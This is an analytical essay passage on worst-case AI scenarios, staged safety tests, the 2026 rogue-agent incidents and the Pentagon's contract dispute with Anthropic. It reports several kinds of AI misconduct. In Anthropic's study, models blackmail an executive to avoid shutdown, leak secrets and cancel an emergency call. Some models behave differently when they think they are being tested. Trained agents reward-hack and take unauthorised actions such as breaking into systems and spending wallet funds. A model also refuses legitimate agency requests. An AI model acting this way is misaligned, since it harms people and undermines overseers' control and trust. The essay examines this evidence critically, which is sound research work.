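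In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. The group thought the section on early 2026, about automated coding, had been accurate. The section on the middle of the year was less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort. Its largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, at least on the survey it had chosen.

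The forecasts then moved sharply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in the autumn that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, a company will probably have a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that the company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI.

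Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, although many sceptics remain.

The evidence for the premise that AI speeds up AI research is uncertain. In a METR trial, programmers took longer when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. Later figures were higher but mostly came from people's own estimates. METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of about two and four times but warns readers to be very careful with both. METR is also uncertain about its estimate for Anthropic and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

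The evidence that progress has accelerated is stronger than the evidence about why. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to models that reason at length before answering. This is hard to reconcile with the view that progress has stalled, but it does not show that AI was speeding up AI research.

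The scenario's account of how AI would improve has held up fairly well, though for a while it looked too fast. Its account of superintelligent systems' goals has not had a comparable test. The accuracy of the coding forecast may be a reason to trust the forecast about 2027 more, but that trust should not automatically extend to the ending in which everybody dies.

### Testing a policy with a scenario

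Kokotajlo and his colleague Joshua Turner proposed another use for such stories in October 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible, detailed scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is following their incentives.

Writing a scenario can expose details that a policy proposal leaves out. Retraining has helped workers who lost their jobs in the past, but if AI can do every office job, the writer has to decide what the workers retrain for and how long it will be before AI and robots can do that work too. Writing a scenario can also show that the steps of a plan are in the wrong order. The AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause in its next story, then realised that neither could check whether the other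 was complying, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. It went back and added a crash programme to develop it.

A policy can be useful even if it would not help in a particular imagined catastrophe. Turner and Kokotajlo ask how a law making AI companies liable for harm would help if OpenBrain were about to lose control of its AI with a Chinese rival two months behind. The law probably wouldn't help. If the situation is plausible, this refutes the claim that liability is enough to keep us safe. It does not show that liability is useless, because the law could still discourage companies from selling a model that helps criminals.

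Describing one plausible future in which a policy works shows only that it could work. Turner and Kokotajlo compare such a scenario to a builder's blueprint, which is not enough reason to hire the builder, though it would be foolish to hire him without one. They also admit that writing a scenario can make its author overconfident, and that a policy should work in many futures besides the one described.

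Kokotajlo and five co-authors applied the method in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this delay but does not predict it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that individual authors give the plan a 3% to 15% chance, and that their analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years at about 48%. He objects that a test of a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on.

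Friedman's objection is sound if the scenario is meant to show that the plan is feasible. In Shue's terms, two cooperative governments are an idealization. But the scenario can still show what the governments would have to do after they had agreed, and a plan with a small chance of adoption may be worth recommending if the alternatives are worse. GO-Science, the British government's science office, avoids the problem in *AI Scenarios 2030* by describing five contrasting futures without any new action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy to each and see where it helps. Helping in four of the five is a harder test for a policy than helping in a single scenario written by its supporters.

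### Readers, bills and lawsuits

These stories reach people in power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Bareis and colleagues fear that dramatic stories distract from harms AI is already causing, since politicians and the public have limited attention.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Participants in all groups were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

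This is good evidence that readers don't have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about a parliament, where a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on biased hiring software. Reading a few headlines is also much milder than spending an hour on a detailed scenario that ends with everyone dead.

In the United States, campaigners have begun to use the warnings in legal arguments. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to stop them from building more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. Such statements may show that the companies knew of a danger, but not how large it is, and a company could answer that it issued the warning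 because it was taking precautions.

A bill must also describe what it forbids. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Legislators can't just ban the AI that would kill everyone, because nobody could identify it in time. They have to choose traits that inspectors can observe, and harmless systems may share them. A November article in Reason argued that the bill would make today's AI a crime. The bill's supporters could accept some of that for the sake of safety, but they would then have to count what people would lose without those systems, a loss that stories about superintelligence leave out.

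## Staged tests of AI models and what they show

Bostrom decided what his paperclip maker would do. In a staged test, researchers also invent a situation, but they put a real AI model in it and record what the model does. For example, they might give the model a folder of made-up emails and let it send replies.

The result of a staged test can surprise the person who wrote the scenario, which makes it evidence in a way that Bostrom's story is not. But the researchers choose the scenario's facts, and they can leave the model with as few options as the captors have in the ticking-bomb story. Whether a test is good evidence also depends on the conclusion someone draws from it.

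| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A model can do this | One well-documented run in which nobody told it to |
| It often does this in such situations | Many runs, several versions of the situation, and a comparison without the suspected cause |
| It will do this in real use | Evidence of how often such situations arise, and of whether the model behaves the same way when they are real |

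A high rate in the test does not settle how the agent behaves in real use, which is a question of external validity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give an AI agent a billion tasks a year. A hundred of these resemble a certain test, and the agent attempts blackmail in 96 of them. If it also attempts blackmail in one in a million of its other tasks, that adds about 1,000 attempts. Most of the harm would come from ordinary tasks, even though the agent looks almost perfectly safe in them.

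### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study of 16 models from several developers. Salib (2025) describes the main scenario in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. The researchers told each model that it was handling a company's email, and in some versions they gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was about to shut the model down and replace it, and that he was having an affair.

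Many of the models threatened to expose him. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports the rates for five of them as 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In another scenario, a competitor asked for confidential plans, and every model leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%. In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. The models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average.

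The study shows that the models could blackmail people and leak information without being told to. When the researchers removed the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked anything, in one run out of a hundred. The threat made a large difference, but a test of this size can't show that the ordinary rate of such behavior is as low as one in a million.

The high rates depended on several stipulations.

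- Kyle was going to wipe the model that afternoon.
- The model had found a secret that would embarrass him.
- In some versions, colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real workplaces usually offer more alternatives.

The researchers relaxed some of the other conditions. In one version the model had no particular goal, and in another its replacement would have the same goals. Salib reports high rates of bad behaviour in these versions too, so the behaviour did not require a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. But these changes removed reasons to blackmail Kyle without giving the model a better way to object.

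Francesca Gomez tested that in a later 2025 study, using the same scenario and ten models. When the models could report the problem to somebody outside the dispute, who would pause the shutdown and review it, the average blackmail rate fell from about 39% to about 1%. Anthropic's figures are therefore much more informative about models without this option than about models with it.

Reporting channels work better in some settings than in others. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) offered one to models that had an opportunity to cheat on a task. Of their 154 reports, 152 came from runs without cheating, but the models used the channel in only 16.4% of cases. The paper warns that offering an alternative to cheating is not enough by itself.

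Salib concludes from Anthropic's study that the law should begin to give AI systems incentives directly, perhaps by imposing duties on them, instead of regulating only the people who make and use them. He argues that similar situations arise often because companies keep replacing their models. Replacements are common, but it must be much rarer for a model facing replacement to also have a useful secret and no other way to object. His proposal also depends on a legal duty changing what a model does, which the study did not test.

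### Nuclear weapons in 95% of games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had AI models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, including one for each model against itself. On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

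Payne reports that 20 of the 21 games (95%) involved tactical nuclear strikes, which are limited attacks on military targets. All-out war was much rarer.

| Model | Games in which it reached the tactical level | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Even these figures need some care. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more violent one, which is how GPT-5.2 reached all-out war both times. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. Payne also counts every action at or above the tactical level, including two that only threaten to destroy cities but rank higher than a tactical strike. The 95% may therefore include some games in which no model chose to use a nuclear weapon.

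The rules and the prompts also encouraged escalation.

- A side won by gaining territory, and the side that acted more aggressively generally gained it.
- One side's gain was the other's loss, so the two could not both benefit from peace.
- Civilian deaths did not affect who won.
- The prompts warned that backing down would be disastrous. In one scenario, they said that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action".
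- In 12 of the 21 games there was a deadline, and the side with less territory when it arrived lost.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But under the rules, a concession helped the other side win and earned nothing in return, so these choices don't show that the models would refuse to compromise in situations where they could gain from it.

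GPT-5.2's results are the best evidence that the situation mattered. It reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios. Even so, a different mix of scenarios could have produced a figure well below 95%.

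Differences between models facing the same scenario are harder to attribute to the prompt. In one game of the scenario that urged a first strike, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. In another game of the same scenario, Claude noted significant gaps in its intelligence reports and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

Payne did not run a version that rewarded peace, and no people played the game for comparison, so the results can't show that these models are more warlike than human leaders would be under the same rules. They do support his more modest warning that a model which seems restrained in one situation may be aggressive in another. A defence ministry that wanted an AI adviser would have good reason to test it with and without a deadline.

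### What chimpanzees can teach AI researchers

In the 1970s many scientists believed that apes were learning human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace went through his recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted Nim's signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was mostly a repeated demand for an orange.

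In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see similar mistakes in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. The team, from the British government's AI Security Institute, objects to the field's reliance on striking anecdotes. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

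Summerfield and colleagues also want better comparisons. Researchers sometimes tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and then to shut itself down, and they treat any failure to shut down as resistance. But the model may just be responding inconsistently to contradictory instructions. To test this, they could tell it to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If its responses are just as inconsistent about desserts, the shutdown result is much less alarming.

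Their complaint about anecdotes doesn't apply very well to the blackmail study, since Anthropic reported rates for many models and included a comparison without the threat. It applies better to parts of Payne's paper. He describes the models' "personalities" partly through quotations selected from about 780,000 words of their reasoning, and readers can't tell how typical those quotations are.

Summerfield and colleagues mainly object that the researchers in the blackmail study wrote a story that led towards blackmail, so it provides little evidence of how often models would do this in less contrived circumstances. This is right, and Anthropic largely agreed. They also compare the models to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. An AI agent that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account still sends a real threat. But the comparison does matter for predicting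 behaviour, since we would need to know which situations lead the model to take on that role.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that the situation is invented. Anthropic's researchers tested this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude blackmailed Kyle in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that it was being tested. Salib concludes that models may behave worse in real use than in the laboratory.

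That may be true, but the researchers did not randomly assign which runs the model would take for real, so something else about those runs could have affected both its guess and its behaviour. Recognition could also have the opposite effect, because a model that notices it is in a story about an executive with a secret might continue the story in the obvious way, with blackmail. A better experiment would vary how realistic the emails are and measure whether the blackmail rate changes.

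Researchers often look for signs that a model has recognised a test in its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This method is becoming less dependable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could reveal about possible misbehaviour.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Researchers who run extreme tests can answer that they are looking for ways a model can fail, not estimating how often it will. Car makers crash cars into concrete walls to find out what breaks, even though few drivers ever hit one head-on. Anthropic described the purpose in much the same way in a 2026 follow-up to the blackmail study. Once researchers have a concrete example of an agent altering records or hiding a code change, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

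Summerfield and colleagues reply that even somebody who cares only about the worst case needs to know whether the behaviour is repeatable. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and we can't know which from one call. They also reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. They are right about what researchers should believe, but the possibility of catastrophe can justify investigating on weaker evidence. One disturbing run is a good reason to do a hundred more, though it wouldn't be enough to justify passing a law.

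The blackmail test led Anthropic to change its safety training. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company blamed the behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test.

A perfect score could also mean that a model had read about Kyle. Anthropic dealt with this in most of its training experiments by using models whose original training had finished before it published the scenario. Newer models may well have read about it, so their scores are weaker evidence. A perfect score can also miss rare failures. If a model resorted to blackmail once in every 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 100 runs would be

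0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Researchers also have to think of a situation before they can test it. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026), writing for OpenAI, accepts that some failures will appear only once people are using a model.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then set up a public page for such cases, which listed 19 by mid-October. One agent had downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website without permission. Another had made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Anthropic has admitted to similar incidents with its own models.

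These cases show that models can take harmful, unauthorised actions outside contrived scenarios. Nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into misbehaving, and the websites belonged to real organisations.

However, the incidents do not confirm everything the staged tests suggested. In the blackmail study, some models wrote that they were acting to avoid being replaced, but the agents that took the hospital data and used the wallet seem to have been trying to finish a task. They ignored other people's rights to reach a goal, as the AIs in the takeover stories do, but this is not evidence that they wanted to survive.

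The agents' written reasoning doesn't establish their motive either. Both questioned whether what they were doing was allowed or ethical, then did it anyway. That would suggest a guilty conscience in a person, but Salib, like Summerfield and colleagues, points out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, believes OpenAI's training probably rewarded successful cheating. If an automated grader fails to detect a cheat, it gives full marks, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. The hospital case fits this explanation, because the grader did not consistently flag the agent's actions. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies put much of the blame on operational mistakes, which gave agents internet access, and on tasks that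 were too hard or impossible.

Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. Better grading would help if training has rewarded cheating. An agent with an impossible task also needs an acceptable way to give up. If a model were really trying to preserve itself, these changes might not be enough.

The incidents are even weaker evidence of frequency. Nineteen is a minimum, since OpenAI discovered many of the cases months after they happened. OpenAI also left out at least one case it knew about, in which its agents took over a German wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that this was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a rate from the 19 cases without knowing how many tasks its agents attempted. Some of the agents were also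 in training or under evaluation, so even a reliable rate for them might not apply to the agents that customers use.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to count incidents in public use. Its study, summarised in OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, found 698 cases of apparent scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, or about 0.4%. The number of cases rose almost fivefold over that period. But people are more likely to post a conversation in which something strange happened, so the rate among all conversations is probably much lower. The increase could mean that models were behaving worse, more people were using agents, or more people were looking for this kind of behaviour.

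Companies could supply much of the missing information. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune in September that existing American transparency laws would not have covered these events and that voluntary disclosure has limits. A law requiring companies to report such incidents would be more useful if it also required them to report how many tasks their agents had attempted and whether each incident happened during training, testing or customer use.

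## A worked case: the missile question in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In contract talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, used a worst-case hypothetical. He asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Anthropic's model Claude to stop missiles flying at the United States. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. A system that shot down missiles by itself might have counted as one.

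The two sides disagree about what Amodei answered. Albergotti (2026) broke the story for Semafor in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration told him Amodei had said that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every contract the company had proposed allowed missile defence and similar uses. The Washington Post's account, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, quotes a defence official's paraphrase of the answer, which Anthropic also denied: "You could call us and we'd work it out."

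Semafor dated the exchange to early December 2025 and the Post dated it to the following month. Semafor's date is probably right. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had asked for calls "in real time".

Michael has since told the story himself on a podcast quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), and on a second podcast. The military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) published a transcript of the second podcast in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*.

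| Account | Attack | Time to respond | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, February | Hypersonic missiles | Not stated | Check with Anthropic during the attack |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, February | An intercontinental missile | Minutes and seconds | Call and we'd work it out |
| SecurityWeek, March | A Chinese hypersonic missile | 90 seconds | "OK, we'll give you an exception for that" |
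| Pirate Wires, March | A hypersonic barrage | 90 seconds | Maybe an exception, but call every time |
| CDR Salamander, August | A Chinese hypersonic missile | Two minutes | "Just give me a call" |

People often change details when they retell a conversation, and Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his account. But in the SecurityWeek version Anthropic simply agrees to an exception, which is close to what the company says happened. Both sides may be partly right, since Amodei could have agreed to allow missile defence and also suggested a phone call for uses the contract didn't cover.

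### How the dispute developed

The missile question was part of a wider disagreement. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the Pentagon wanted four AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei's reasons, according to Nolan (2026) in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, were that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that it could combine people's location records, browsing history and social contacts into a portrait of any American's life.

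On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, a California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November.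 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anyone who hears a worst-case hypothetical in a policy argument can ask five questions about it, and this dispute provides enough facts to answer them.

### Which conclusion is it offered for?

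Pentagon officials have used the missile question to support three conclusions. The most modest, which Anthropic says it agreed with, is that a ban on autonomous weapons needs an exception. One case is enough to show that, as with the ticking-bomb hypothetical.

The second conclusion is that the military needs permission for all lawful purposes. The missile case can't establish this by itself. For example, it gives no reason to drop the limit on surveillance, because shooting down a missile doesn't require watching Americans.

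Michael had a better argument, based on several cases. He described a swarm of drones attacking a base where soldiers were asleep, and Anthropic agreed to an exception for that as well. Michael concluded that exceptions would never be enough, because he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. He also cited a real case, in which Anthropic's older terms had prohibited using Claude to plan strikes with missiles or bombs. Planning such strikes is ordinary work for an army, so this is good evidence that the company had written some of its terms without understanding its customer. But the hypothetical missile and drone attacks both involve incoming weapons, so one clause could cover them. To show that exceptions would never be enough, Michael needed a legitimate use that Anthropic still refused to allow.

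The third conclusion is that Anthropic was a danger to national security. In a memo justifying the label, Michael wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to the December meeting. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits.

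If Amodei did ask for a phone call, that might be a good reason to choose another supplier. But it is weak evidence of sabotage, because a saboteur would be unlikely to announce his conditions in front of 20 people.

### Which stipulations carry the verdict?

The hypothetical assumes that Claude works, that no other system would serve and that there is no time to ask.

There was good reason to doubt that Claude would work. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's best-known AI project, wrote that language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). Gregory Katsas, one of the appeals judges, said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). He meant this to support the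 Pentagon's label, but it also weakens the Pentagon's hypothetical, which assumes Claude would work.

An unreliable model could still be useful against missiles. Michael wanted AI to tell warheads from decoys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack consists of 10 warheads and 90 decoys, and that Claude classifies 90% of each correctly. It would select

warheads: 10 × 0.90 = 9

decoys: 90 × 0.10 = 9.

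A defender with 20 interceptors could fire at all 18 objects and, if every shot hit, destroy nine warheads. Firing at 20 randomly chosen objects would destroy about two warheads.

Suppose an autonomous weapon with the same accuracy is looking for 10 enemy fighters in a town with 990 civilians. It would select nine fighters and 99 civilians. The case for missile defence therefore holds despite some doubt about Claude's accuracy, but it doesn't apply to weapons that attack people. Michael relied on much the same difference when he said that intercepting a missile in space was low-risk.

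It is also doubtful that no other system would work. Michael was thinking of Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system that would put weapons in space, and nobody knows yet what software it will need. For decades, some warships have had guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles without using a language model.

Officials gave conflicting accounts of how much they needed Claude in particular. Ma (2026) reports that the Pentagon's dependence on it had shocked Michael, and an official told Axios that other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. But Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. If he was right, Anthropic's refusal would not have left the country undefended. Otherwise, the missile case was a strong reason to find a second supplier, which the Pentagon could do without changing Anthropic's terms.

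The assumption that time would be short is the most secure. Calling a company during a missile attack would be absurd with 90 seconds left and hardly better with the half hour or so that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. But the 90 seconds start when somebody detects the missile. Engineers would have to connect Claude to sensors and weapons and test it long before then, and the two sides could agree on permission at that stage. The ticking-bomb story similarly leaves out the torturer's training.

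The hypothetical also assumes that lack of permission would stop the defence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had it. An officer who used Claude without calling Anthropic would have broken a contract but could still have shot down the missile.

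A refusal by Claude itself would be more serious, since with 90 seconds left it could be fatal. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The remedy for such refusals is to test the model in advance and train it differently if necessary. Signing a contract allowing use for all lawful purposes would not change how the model behaves.

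### Would facts trigger the rule, or beliefs?

In the hypothetical, missiles really are on their way, but a real rule would apply whenever a person or a computer believed they were. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

If no attack were under way, an automatic defence would waste interceptors and might alarm other countries, while an automatic counterattack could start a nuclear war. An exception for missile defence should therefore cover only shooting down incoming weapons, not "responding to an attack" in general. The Pentagon told the Post that a human would remain involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons.

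Permission for all lawful purposes would also depend on a belief, since officials would act on their own view of what was lawful. A court might disagree later, but secret uses seldom reach a court. Under the arrangement that Michael attributes to Anthropic, the company would decide instead. That would be worse in an emergency, because an executive would know much less about the attack than the officer calling him.

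### What is the worst case on the other side?

A general permission, like any precaution, could itself lead to disaster. Officials might use Claude to build a file on every American, or put it in a weapon that kills the wrong people. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that the military had no interest in mass surveillance, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

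This answer does not fully address Amodei's concern that existing law allows the government to buy and combine pieces of data that would each reveal very little. Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its AI. If such collection is legal, a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not prevent it.

Anthropic's limits have a worst case too. The next surprise attack might be a kind nobody listed, and soldiers could die while lawyers argued about whether an exception covered it. Michael also feared that the company might withdraw its software in the middle of an operation. The California court's findings make that unlikely for models the military already has. They do not rule out that Anthropic might design a future model to refuse certain military tasks, which Katsas called a reasonable fear.

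### What evidence bears on likelihood?

A missile attack on the United States is plausible, since several hostile or rival states have the missiles to carry one out. But the danger that matters here is the narrower one that Anthropic's terms would get in the way of using Claude to stop an attack that other systems couldn't. Nobody has published an estimate of how likely that is.

The available evidence suggests that Anthropic was unlikely to interfere with the use of Claude. The military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 with the two limits in place, and the California court cited only positive feedback about its performance outside the talks over those limits. The closest thing to interference concerned the January 2026 capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Officials say an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in a way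 that implied disapproval. Anthropic denies this, and Michael identified no action the company took to stop Claude's use.

There is also little evidence about the likelihood of misuse. As O'Brien noted, officials had not explained in detail how they wanted to use Claude. Neither side can therefore usefully estimate how likely its worst case is. The Pentagon could reduce the uncertainty by describing its intended uses, at least to Congress in secret, and by measuring how often Claude refuses legitimate military requests.

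Permission for missile defence doesn't need to wait for those numbers. Agreeing to it in advance has very little downside, so even a tiny chance of needing it is reason enough. The same argument does not work for a general permission, which could itself lead to disasters.

### A general permission or a narrow exception?

The Pentagon's best argument is that an officer with minutes or seconds to act can't negotiate, so somebody must settle the permission beforehand. She shouldn't have to search a list of exceptions either. Suppose that 20 urgent new uses arise over the next 20 years, and that each independently has a 90% chance of falling under an exception that somebody has already written. The chance that at least one does not is

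1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The missile case fully supports settling permission in advance. It supports a permission for all lawful purposes only if no narrower wording would be flexible enough. But a clause allowing Claude to help intercept any incoming weapon would cover missiles, drones and weapons not yet invented, though not new ways of attacking an enemy or collecting intelligence. The Pentagon may need those too, but it would have to argue for them with other examples.

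Anthropic can say that a narrow exception solves the problem in the hypothetical while keeping its limits everywhere else. That is true if the exception applies automatically, as the company says its drafts provided, but not if an officer would have to telephone first. The wording of the contract therefore matters more than the disputed sentence. Even a workable exception for missile defence would not show that the ban on other autonomous weapons is wise, or that a private company should decide.

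Moving from a single act to a general rule raises the question of who should write the rule. The legal publication Lawfare, which Albergotti cites, argued that Congress should set the terms for military AI, rather than a defence secretary and the head of a start-up. Congress could permit automatic missile defence and still restrict surveillance that uses commercially purchased data, and its rules would apply to every supplier. A general would not have to learn different limits for each company's model, and the limits would stay in place when the Pentagon changed suppliers.
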